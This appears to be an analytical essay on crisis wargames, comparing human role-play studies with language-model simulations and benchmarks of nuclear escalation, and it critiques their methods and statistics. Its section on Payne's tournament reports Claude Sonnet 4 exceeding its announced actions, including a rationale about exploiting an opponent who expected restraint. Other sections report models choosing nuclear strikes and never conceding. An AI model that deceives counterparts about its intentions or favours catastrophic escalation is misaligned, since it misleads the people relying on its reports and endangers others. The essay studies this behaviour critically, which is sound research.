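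Armstrong (2002) answers reviewers' objections to the first study in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*. He compared the easy disputes with the hard ones to check whether Green had picked disputes that were unusually hard to judge, and found that role-play cut errors by about half in both groups. One reviewer objected that Green gave different groups different amounts of time, but Armstrong considers this a strength. Armstrong is not a neutral judge of the study, however, because he had supplied the role-play results for four of the six disputes and had told Green before the review that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers.

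Green concedes that eight disputes is a small sample and that his game theorists apparently built no formal models. He also notes that for six of the eight, researchers listed the possible decisions after the dispute was over. Someone who knows how a dispute ended can easily write a description that unintentionally leads players towards that ending. Green recommends using unresolved disputes, which would remove this problem.

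The study's biggest weakness as evidence about wargames is that only one of its eight disputes was between states close to war. In 1975 Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, Iraq was losing its water, and both armies were massing on the border. The players could have Iraq declare war, Iraq bomb the dam or Syria release more water. In reality Syria released more water, and nine of ten student groups chose that outcome. But students who always avoid war would also have scored well, so Green would have needed some crises that ended in war to tell good judgement from reluctance to fight.

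His results also can't validate a rate. If 30% of groups choose war in some scenario, researchers would need many similar real crises to check whether about 30% of them ended in war, but each crisis happens only once.

The best evidence that interaction matters comes from a follow-up study, *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009), which asked people to put themselves in each party's shoes and predict the decision without acting anything out. Naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and second-year university students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups who acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. Imagining the other side's position seems to help very little without an opponent who responds. The cyber experiment by Schneider and colleagues had only part of this interaction, since its players argued with their teammates but had no opponent.

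### Experts, the public and groups

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues also rely on elite players. Green's studies offer little evidence on whether such players are needed. Students produced his best forecasts, but nearly all his role-players were students, so he could not compare them with experts in the same roles. He tried experts once, with two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators, who role-played the nurses' dispute for ninety minutes without settling it. When he asked how it would have ended, both groups gave the right answer.

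Joshua Kertzer made a much larger comparison in 2022, collecting experiments run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, officials and military officers. For each of 162 treatments, he tested whether the effect differed between the two groups. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that 39 of the differences were statistically significant, and that 19 (12%) remained so after a correction for multiple tests. Kertzer concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap between elites and the public. He also attributed many differences in attitudes more to elites' characteristics, such as education and age, than to their knowledge.

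A failure to find a difference does not show that two groups respond alike. If there were no real differences, about eight of the 162 tests would have been significant by chance before the correction. The actual number was 39, which suggests that some of the differences are real. Guntermann and Lenz add the more serious objection that most of the treatments hardly affected anyone. If neither officials nor students react to a paragraph in a survey, the effects on both groups will be close to zero and will therefore appear to match. After dropping unsuitable treatments and merging similar ones, Guntermann and Lenz found only 30 that clearly affected the elites, and in 19 of those (63%) the public responded differently.

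That 63% is probably too high. Many elite samples were small, and effects that reach significance in small samples are usually overestimates, which also widens the apparent gap with the public. The true figure could be anywhere between the two. There is better evidence that elites and the public choose each option at similar rates. Guntermann and Lenz compared people who had received no treatment and found a correlation of 0.87 between elite and public answers, so options that were popular with one group were usually popular with the other. Even with a correlation that high, one group could be consistently more willing to use force.

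These experiments studied politicians and officials, but very few people ever sit in a war cabinet. The experiments also don't settle how elite players differ from others in wargames, which slides by Reddie (2024) list as an open question.

Leaders also rarely decide alone, and a group may not correct its members' biases, though many people expect it to. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) examines this for psychological biases that favour hawkish choices. People tend to discount an offer because an adversary made it, to assume that an adversary's harmful acts are deliberate, and to gamble when facing a loss. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that groups "may be just as likely as individuals" to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022).

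This makes it less likely that teams held back from nuclear use simply because discussion made them wiser. Groups may still launch less often than individuals, because even a group that shares its members' biases may need several people to agree to a launch.

### Which way the distortions push

Most wargames distort behaviour in ways their designers know about. To compare human players with models, researchers need to know whether each distortion makes the players look more or less aggressive than real leaders.

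Nobody dies in a wargame, so players can make drastic moves without real consequences. This probably raises the rate of nuclear use, especially when a player answers to nobody. But players also feel none of the grief and rage that follow a real attack. Early in a crisis, the lack of consequences probably matters more than the lack of emotion. After a city is destroyed, real leaders could be more violent than any player, or too horrified to continue.

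*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, a War on the Rocks commentary by League and Dawson (2026), describes a bias toward action. One likely reason for it is that people who have given up an afternoon to manage a crisis want to manage it, while a real government can wait for weeks. This almost certainly inflates escalation, particularly conventional moves such as air strikes and blockades.

A three-hour game leaves little time for back channels, reconsideration or mediation, so it probably makes a settlement less likely. In Green's study, for example, judging the experienced negotiators only by what they had agreed when he stopped them would have counted their talks as a failure. But a short game also leaves out exhaustion, accidents and weeks of angry headlines, all of which could make a real crisis worse.

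**Designer influence** can bias a game in either direction, depending on what the designer or sponsor wants. Adjudicators may steer a game, as Tecott warns, and when hurried they may also guess the result of a battle instead of modelling it. Outsiders will struggle to detect either problem. Rubel (2019) writes in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that there are no accepted criteria for deciding whether a game is fatally flawed, and that the verdict on a prominent game too often reflects organisational politics. Games with unwelcome results may therefore be easier to dismiss.

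**Volunteer experts.** Relying on volunteers may bias a wargame, because the players' own choices are the data. Volunteers may be more comfortable with force than their colleagues, or they may have thought harder about its dangers, so the direction of any bias is unknown. Green's forecasting study also relied on volunteers, with 21 forecasts from the 558 game theorists he emailed. Armstrong sees no harm in that case, because the experts were predicting other people's behaviour and the keenest may be the best at it.

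Having few independent games makes an estimated rate less certain without pushing it up or down. RAND's social scientists saw no nuclear use in four runs, but if half of all such games ended in nuclear use, four runs without it would still happen about 6% of the time. Pauly's two cases in 26 games are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 25%, even if we generously assume that the games were independent and alike. Adding players to a team doesn't help much, because the team still produces only one decision.

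Human wargames probably overstate how often real governments escalate with conventional moves. A model that escalates more than the expert players is therefore probably even further from how real leaders behave, while one that escalates somewhat less may be closer than the experts are. For nuclear use, some distortions raise the rate in human games and others lower it, and nobody knows which are stronger.

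### What the historical record can check

It is hard to check against history whether wargames predict decisions to use nuclear weapons. Only the United States has used them in war, twice in August 1945, against an enemy that had none. No leader has ever ordered their use against a state that could respond with nuclear weapons.

The absence of nuclear war since then says less about a game's accuracy than it seems to. Suppose that there have been twenty crises as dangerous as the second scenario in the cyber experiment, where 9% of teams used nuclear weapons. If real leaders had the same 9% chance each time, the probability of no nuclear use in any of them would be

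$$0.91^{20}\approx 0.15$$

A record with no nuclear use would therefore be unsurprising, but it would be almost impossible if the chance were 73% per crisis, as in SIGNAL's control games. The figure of twenty crises is invented and probably too high, since that scenario involves one nuclear-armed state invading another. With fewer comparable crises, a record with no nuclear use would rule out even less.

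Governments make lesser decisions far more often. They mobilise troops, put forces on alert, impose blockades, order limited strikes and accept or reject talks in some crises but not in others. Historians can also study how leaders reached those decisions. In a talk, Kertzer (2022) presented a dataset of 2,881 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, which he and his colleagues used to argue that hawkish advisers affect what the state does. Researchers could run games with more and less hawkish cabinets to see whether the same pattern appears.

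Researchers can also replay a historical case and compare the players' decisions with the real ones, as *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming*, in Small Wars Journal, suggests for battles with known outcomes. Players who recognise the case would spoil the test, so Green disguised his newer disputes and excluded anyone who identified them. Researchers have also begun to compare language models' decisions with those made in historical crises, but the models may be more likely to recognise a case because they were trained on far more history than Green's students had read.

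A game that passes such tests could still be wrong about nuclear use, where the gap between the stakes in a game and in reality is greatest. Failing the tests would be more informative than passing them. If players repeatedly order air strikes in crises where real governments sent diplomats, their rate of escalation is a poor standard for judging a language model.

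## Crisis games played only by language models

In the two best-known model-only games, language models ran nuclear-armed states and escalated, but the games have little else in common. In one, the researchers added up every hostile move by eight countries. The other set two superpowers against each other, and its rules gave territory to whichever escalated further. The games' headline rates mean little without knowing what the researchers counted and what the rules rewarded.

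### Eight nations over fourteen days

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran the earlier of the two studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They wrote short descriptions of eight fictional nations, loosely based on real states, and had a copy of the same language model play each one. A game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. Every turn, a nation chose up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack, and could send as many messages as it liked. All nations' actions took effect at the same time. A separate model, GPT-3.5, then summarised the consequences, and its summary was included in the next day's prompts. The researchers told the players that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention that this was a simulation.

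The study tested five models, all now several generations old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. All but GPT-4-Base had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that rewards the answers people prefer and discourages harmful ones. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 games. One scenario opened with an invasion, another with a cyberattack, and a neutral one with no incident.

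To measure escalation, the researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave an action at level $x$ a score of

$$2^x-4$$

De-escalation therefore scores −2, a status-quo action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. The scores rise so steeply because the researchers consider going nuclear a much bigger step than turning violent in the first place. A nation's score for the day is the total for all its actions, and the published figures are averages across the eight nations. These are the results for the neutral scenario:

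| Model | Average daily score | Violent actions per game | Nuclear actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

The score is a poor measure of how violent a model was. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Base have similar scores, but GPT-4-Base ordered 17 times as many nuclear strikes. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that nuclear strikes account for more than half of GPT-4-Base's score but only about 3% of GPT-3.5's, which came mainly from posturing and non-violent escalation. Llama-2-Chat used force in this scenario and GPT-4 never did, yet Llama-2-Chat's score is less than half of GPT-4's.

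GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 used no nuclear weapons in any scenario. One or two of every thousand actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat were nuclear. These rates can't be compared with the human ones because they are shares of actions, while the human rates are shares of games or teams. An average of 1.2 strikes per game could mean one or two strikes in most games or a dozen in a single game.

Rivera and colleagues report that all five models escalated at the start, which means only that the first day's score was above zero. One act of posturing outweighs a single peace initiative, so even a fairly cautious government could score above zero. The trend over time is more informative. No model de-escalated significantly in any scenario, and average scores ended higher than they began in every group, though most of these increases could be due to chance. The largest increase was GPT-3.5's in the neutral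 scenario, from 10.15 to 26.02. Rivera and colleagues call this a 256% rise, but it is 156%. All the models also built up their armed forces.

The researchers were particularly worried by sudden jumps, since scores in some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rose by more than half in a single turn. This is partly due to the scoring system, in which one nuclear strike by one nation adds 7.5 points to that day's average, not much less than GPT-4's average for a whole day.

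The most quoted rationales come from GPT-4-Base. Its rationale for one full nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." On another turn it gave the opening text of *Star Wars* as its reasoning, then started peace negotiations. GPT-4-Base was not trained to follow instructions, and such models often just continue the text they are given. Rivera and colleagues rightly say that it does not represent the models that companies release. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both this study and the human cyber experiment, nevertheless said that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", according to OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. That description fits GPT-4-Base much better than GPT-4 or Claude 2.0.

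Even the neutral scenario, in which nothing had happened yet, included reasons for aggression. The prompt described Orange, one of the eight nations, as wanting its historic borders back "by all available means, including military interventions", and rated it 10 out of 10 for aggression. The menu of actions included a note that a full nuclear attack "can lead to territorial expansion". A model that had Orange attack its neighbours may only have been playing the role described in the prompt.

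Rivera and colleagues also consider the models' lack of de-escalation unusual compared with how people behave in similar wargames. But no people played this game, and one of the human studies they cite is the cyber experiment, in which most teams ordered air attacks after the enemy invaded.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne used newer models, with two players in each game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The two states resemble the superpowers of about 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and a cautious young president, while State Beta has 347 warheads, a far larger army and an unpredictable premier. The games used seven scenarios, with reasons to fight that ranged from a test of alliances to fear of a first strike.

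Both sides moved at the same time, and Payne measured how often their actions differed from what they had announced. At the lower levels of the ladder, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle range, where the options begin to include nuclear weapons, it went further than announced 70% of the time. In one rationale it described exploiting an opponent who expected restraint, so at least some of the mismatch looks like deliberate deception. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time, and its other actions sometimes went further than announced and sometimes fell short.

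Payne gives nuclear use as a percentage of each model's games. Each model has 14 appearances, because a game against itself counts twice, and all his percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 14:

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 14 (100%) | 14 (100%) | 13 (93%) |
| "Tactical use" or above | 12 (86%) | 11 (79%) | 9 (64%) |
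| Strategic threat or above | 9 (64%) | 4 (29%) | 5 (36%) |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 (7%) | 2 (14%) |

With fourteen appearances per model, one appearance changes a rate by seven percentage points. Claude's apparent lead over Gemini in tactical use is only one appearance, and the sample is far too small to rank models that close together.

The second row may also include some sides that never fired a nuclear weapon. On Payne's ladder, threatening the enemy's cities ranks above limited nuclear use. His labels suggest that he counted every action from limited use upwards, which would include sides that only threatened cities among those that used tactical weapons. This probably inflates the count only slightly, since he mentions three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

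Three times, a side launched all-out war, meaning a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Gemini chose to do so once. GPT-5.2 did it twice without choosing to, because of the rule that imitates accidents. Under that rule, the software had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of raising any action at the level of nuclear signalling or above by one to three rungs, depending on how the model itself had rated the risk of miscalculation. GPT-5.2 had ordered a final nuclear warning, one rung below all-out war, in one game and several tactical strikes, three rungs below, in the other. It had called the strikes "strictly limited to military targets". The software turned both orders into all-out war, but Payne still writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose it.

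Payne sees these two games as evidence that GPT-5.2 kept some restraint even under extreme pressure. That fairly describes its choices. But accidents occurred in 86% of the games, so a leader who orders an action one rung short of destroying a country is accepting a serious risk of destroying it. The accident rule may also have inflated the figures for tactical nuclear use, since a nuclear threat against enemy forces is only one rung below an actual strike.

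GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Nine of the 21 games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended at a deadline between turn 12 and turn 20, and the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of eight with deadlines, while Claude won all six open-ended games and two of six with deadlines.

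This difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The first-strike scenario included the statement "success requires decisive nuclear action", and the regime-survival scenario included "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

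Some evidence suggests that the deadline itself mattered. The scenario about mineral deposits contained no such invitation to use nuclear weapons, yet GPT-5.2 used them in both of its games there. On the last turn of one game, it wrote that it was behind and had no later turn in which to recover, and that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". Payne also mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when nothing enforced the deadline, though he does not list that scenario among those used for the nine open-ended games.

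Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game. The most accommodating move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which models did 45 times (6.9% of their decisions). Payne finds the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but his rules for winning make it less puzzling.

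### Where the 95% figure comes from

In the study, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 of 21 games (95%), and at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95%). Commentators have mixed up these two figures. In the one game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling.

Payne's university reported the first figure in a press release, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), which says that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Panda and Reddie say that at least one side signalled in 95% of games, but this happened in every game. Other accounts reported the second figure and made it sound worse. OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), a summary labelled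 as AI-generated, says that the models deployed nuclear weapons in 95% of scenarios. There were only seven scenarios, so the share cannot be 95%. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) says that all the models used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all simulations, which is wrong for GPT-5.2. The headline of Tom's Guide's *We're doomed* says that AIs launch nuclear weapons "95% of the time".

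The rate depends on whether one counts appearances or games. The table above shows 32 appearances at the tactical level or higher out of 42, or 76%. At least one side reached that level in 20 games, so both sides must have reached it in 12 games and only one side in the other eight.

The rate of nuclear use is far lower as a share of decisions. Payne counts 28 decisions at the tactical nuclear level or above that were followed by a turn in which the response could be observed. Even if every side's final move in every game was also nuclear, the total would be at most 70 of 658 decisions, or 11%.

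As in SIGNAL, a modest risk on each turn adds up over a long game. The average game lasted almost 16 turns, which means about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried a constant 9% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

$$1-0.91^{31}\approx 0.95$$

By coincidence, 9% is also the share of human teams that used nuclear weapons in the second scenario of the cyber experiment, where each team made a single decision. The comparison of 95% with 9% therefore doesn't establish that models are ten times as willing as people to use nuclear weapons. Nor do the matching 9% figures show that the models were as restrained as people. The risk surely varied from turn to turn, and the human teams were responding to an invasion that had already begun, whereas many of the models' decisions came early in a crisis.

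### How the rules can produce escalation

**Winning conditions.** In Payne's game, territory represented every kind of advantage. Each turn, the software compared the two sides' actions and moved territory towards the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the difference. A lead of five points won the game outright. A side that answered an artillery barrage with a nuclear strike therefore gained territory, while a side that offered concessions lost it unless the enemy conceded even more.

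Using nuclear weapons wore down both sides' forces. If both sides used them at the lowest tactical level, each lost about 23% of its conventional forces that turn. But civilian deaths and destroyed cities did not count towards the result. The RAND mathematicians' game treated damage in much the same way, and its human players also used nuclear weapons.

Although the models saw no rung numbers, they saw the territorial balance and the record of earlier moves, so they could have worked out that choosing higher rungs was to their advantage. The briefs also gave them reasons to escalate. In the alliance scenario, for example, the brief said that backing down would set off a cascade of defections. These incentives explain why no model surrendered or withdrew, but they explain less well why none made even a symbolic gesture, which would have conceded hardly more than the return to pre-crisis positions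 that models chose 45 times.

A victory rule is not necessary for escalation, however. Rivera's game had no winner, and some of its models still ordered invasions.

Six of Payne's 30 options are at the tactical nuclear level or above. A player that picked at random would choose one of them on 20% of turns, and would do so at least once in about 96% of 15-turn games. None of the three models has a per-game rate that high. The models were clearly not picking at random, since a random player would also have chosen a concession on more than a quarter of its turns, and they conceded less often than that. But when a fifth of the options are nuclear, a high per-game rate is weak evidence of a player's tendency to escalate.

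A menu also makes drastic action easy, because a player can order a nuclear strike by choosing one item, without working out targets, consulting allies or planning for the aftermath. Human teams in the cyber experiment chose from a list too, but they had to write a plan and agree on it with colleagues.

**Deadlines.** The cleanest evidence on known end points comes from a much simpler game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, each of two players repeatedly chooses between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The best result is to attack a player who does nothing, and the worst is to do nothing while the other attacks. All games could last for up to ten rounds, but only some players knew this. The study covers 320 games, with 80 in each version:

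| Version | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 65% |
| Three players, length unknown | 81% |
| Two players, length known to be ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players, length unknown, public messages allowed | 42.5% |

Here the researcher changed only what the players knew about the length of the game. The effect was greatest for Anthropic's Sonnet, whose two-player games never ended in war when the length was unknown and always did when it was known. Many players wrote out the textbook game-theory argument that both sides should attack in the tenth and last round, because there is no future cooperation left to protect, and that cooperation is therefore pointless in the ninth round too, and so on back to the first. War began in the first round in 60 of the 80 games with a known length.

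This effect differs from GPT-5.2's last-minute strikes in Payne's tournament, where the model fell behind and gambled as time ran out. A deadline can therefore cause escalation at the start or the end of a game. Human players can also escalate because of a deadline. In SIGNAL, leaving out the final round lowered the rate of nuclear use, although a game with one fewer round also has fewer chances for it.

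The software that adjudicated Payne's games let a threat against cities gain no more territory than a threat against military forces until a player had used a nuclear weapon. After that, threats against cities counted in full. Payne wanted the rule to reflect the idea that threats need credibility, but it also gives a player who plans to threaten cities a reason to fire a tactical weapon first.

In Rivera's game, GPT-3.5 always wrote the account of each day, which shaped the next day's decisions. It also had the highest escalation score of any player. The researchers chose it for this role to save money and did not expect the choice to matter much. They may be right, but if GPT-3.5 tends to write that tensions remain high, its accounts could push all eight nations in the same direction.

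### Objectives or training text?

This evidence does not show how much of the escalation comes from the rules and how much from the models. OODA Loop quotes Schneider's own comment on the 2024 study's results: "We don't really know why that is."

Having read both studies, League and Dawson expected a lot of escalation when they ran their own model-only game. Their players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. The players set their own agendas and wrote their moves in their own words. In the first version, they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

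League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the model's disposition, cause escalation. They offer this only as a hypothesis because they ran each version just a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways: it had no set goals and used free-text moves. They do not know which difference prevented escalation, and they want a programme of controlled experiments to find out.

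The third version of the game narrows down the possible causes a little. The moves were apparently still written in free text, so a menu of moves is not necessary for nuclear use. But Red seems to have kept its new weapons too, and nobody tested the objective without them.

A model's disposition also shows in how it pursues an assigned objective. If a model resorts to nuclear weapons when told to settle a border dispute on good terms, that matters to a staff that gives an objective with every question. Another player with the same instruction might have offered a land swap or waited ten years. To tell whether the objective or the player's disposition explains the escalation, researchers would have to give the same objective to different players and see whether they all escalate.

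Rivera and colleagues had already run a partial test. They removed the nations' goals from the prompt but kept their history, and replayed the neutral scenario ten times with each of three models. GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, which had taken hardly any to begin with, showed no significant change. The average escalation score did not change significantly for any of the three. Goals may therefore account for much of GPT-3.5's violence, but the models still escalated in milder ways without goals.

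Panda and Reddie suggest that the cause may lie in the models' training data. The classics of nuclear strategy deal with threats, commitment and resolve, and far less has been written on how to end a nuclear war or tolerate a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express doubts in private discussions that rarely reach the open internet. A model trained on this material would learn a distorted picture of how leaders think. Rivera and colleagues proposed a similar explanation in 2024 and said it needed testing.

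The theory that models escalate because of the strategic writing they were trained on has still not been tested directly. None of these studies varied the training text, and the companies that make the models disclose little about it. League and Dawson's first two versions count against the simplest form of the theory, since models trained on Cold War strategy should have escalated there too. The strategic literature may influence models only when the brief resembles the problems it discusses, such as how to make an enemy back down. That would also explain why an explicit objective made such a difference. The training text and the brief would then both contribute to escalation, and League and Dawson's results cannot separate their effects.

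Payne suspects that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that a deadline can overcome this reluctance. (Panda and Reddie attribute nearly the opposite hypothesis to him, that RLHF makes models escalate.) GPT-4-Base's behaviour fits the idea that such training restrains models. But GPT-4-Base also differs from GPT-4 in how well it follows instructions, and some of its nuclear strikes may reflect incoherent output more than aggression.

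In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether users can reduce escalation. They reran Rivera's neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small open model, changing one thing at a time and running ten games for each version. They either changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, or made a short addition to the prompt.

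| Version | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original prompt | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Adds a 50-word summary of research on escalation | | −8% |
| Asks for thoughts on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Asks for thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear actions fell from an average of about 0.6 per game to zero, but escalation still grew over the 14 days. On the last day, the average escalation score was 6.5 with that prompt and 11.1 without it.

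The effect of temperature is the most interesting result for the question of causes. It suggests that some of the escalation was noise. At a high temperature, a model more often picks actions that it considers unlikely, and Rivera's scale makes such slips expensive, since the worst one costs 60 points while the best earns only −2. A player choosing evenly among the six levels of severity would average 17 points per action. Random choices therefore push the score up even if the model has no leaning towards war. (How consistently models answer when asked the same question again is a matter that other researchers have tested directly.)

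The summary of research is a small test of the theory that models escalate because their training text contains too little about the dangers of escalation. If that were the reason, reminding them of the dangers should reduce escalation, but the summary hardly reduced it. However, fifty words can't offset an imbalance in the training text, and the summary was mostly about how adversaries misread each other, with nothing on how to accept a loss.

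Elbaum and Panter's evidence is not enough to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard case, expecting it to escalate more than the models in the earlier study because it had less safety training. But its baseline score of 6.37 is well below GPT-4's 9.8 and less than a third of GPT-3.5's, so it wasn't an especially hard case. The most effective prompt also told the model, in effect, to de-escalate. It is useful for a staff to know that this works, but the game did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that peacefully conceded everything would have scored very well.

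The models' aggression rankings change between games, which is perhaps the best reason to doubt that each model has a fixed level of aggression. In Payne's tournament, Claude Sonnet 4 went nuclear most often and GPT-5.2 least. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest share of games ending in war, at 96% across the four versions, and Anthropic's Sonnet had the lowest, at 32.5%. Differences between model versions may explain some of this reversal, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are not the same system. Still, a staff that chose the most peaceful model in one of these games as its adviser would get a model from the company whose model was the most aggressive in the other.

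## Repeated-question tests of models on foreign and nuclear policy

Two runs of a wargame soon stop being comparable. If a model sends a warship on the first turn of one run and an envoy on the first turn of another, the second-turn prompts describe different situations, so a different second move may be sensible. Researchers who want to measure how consistent a model's answers are can avoid this problem by replacing the game with a short scenario. They ask the model many times what a state should do, either keeping the question unchanged or altering one detail.

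These tests have no opponent and the answers have no consequences, so it is easy to see how often a model contradicts itself and how much its answer depends on the wording of the question. But the tests leave out what builds up over a multi-turn game, such as bluffs, losses and an approaching deadline. Because the model recommends an action instead of leading a state, the results are more relevant to decision support than to how human leaders behave.

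### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models from American and Chinese developers with questions about nuclear policy. It comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI.

Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate a crisis. The other 75 cover arms control, action against another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons, with 25 on each. The scenarios leave the acting state blank, so the researchers could put different countries in the same situation. They also added sentences to some versions, for example about a threat to the state's survival. These variations produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered each prompt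 five times, which gave 380,560 responses across all the models.

In the escalation questions, the models wrote a short rationale and chose one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts with five identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
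| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Qwen3 | 45% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |

The headline figure, the share of responses choosing either nuclear threats or nuclear use, ranges from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these responses are threats, and nuclear use averages about 0.7% of responses across the models. A model that picked at random would choose one of the two nuclear options 40% of the time.

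GPT-5.2 also played in Payne's tournament, where it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 9 of its 14 appearances. In the benchmark it recommended nuclear use in fewer than one response in 10,000. Over 16 turns, that rate would add up to a risk of less than 0.2%, so the length of Payne's games cannot explain the gap. His games also had rewards for escalating, deadlines and mounting losses, and they made the model a leader instead of an adviser. Nobody has measured the effect of each of these differences separately, but GPT-5.2's answers to single questions would have predicted its play very poorly.

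A model's restraint in a crisis does not carry over to other nuclear questions. Gemini advised against any escalation more often than the other models, yet it advised against cooperating on arms control in 69% of responses, compared with 41% for ERNIE. None of the models recommended building nuclear weapons in more than about 1% of responses.

### Asking the same question again

On average, the models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation prompts. That sounds worse than it is, because five matching answers are a strict test. A model that gave its usual answer 84.5% of the time on every prompt would produce the same figure:

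$$0.845^5\approx 0.43$$

The same hypothetical model would give its usual answer at least four times out of five on about 83% of prompts. The real models did so on only 67%, so their consistency must vary a lot between prompts, with nearly uniform answers to some questions and very mixed answers to others.

On 11% of prompts, the five answers included both "no escalation" and a nuclear threat or nuclear use. For DeepSeek, the share was 23%. A staff officer who asked a model one of these questions only once would not know that the opposite advice was also likely.

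Part of the variation comes from the order of the options, which Jensen and colleagues shuffled for every run. A model unaffected by the order would choose each position equally often. In the arms-control questions, which have two options, Llama chose the second option 65% of the time and GPT-5.2 chose it 62% of the time. The effect was smaller in the escalation questions.

Consistency also does not guarantee good advice. Gemini was by far the most consistent model, but it recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other.

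A real staff would more likely ask for a few paragraphs of advice than for a letter from A to E, and prose is harder to compare. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, found a way to do it. They described a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait to five models, all now several generations old, and asked each what the president should do. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared all 190 possible pairs and averaged the differences:

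$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{1}{190}\sum_{i<j}\bigl[1-B(a_i,a_j)\bigr]$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are two of the answers, and $B$ is BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are. A small language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and BERTScore matches each word with the one in the other text whose numbers are closest. "Foreign cars" and "imported cars" therefore count as similar. Inconsistency is 0 for identical answers and about 1 for unrelated ones.

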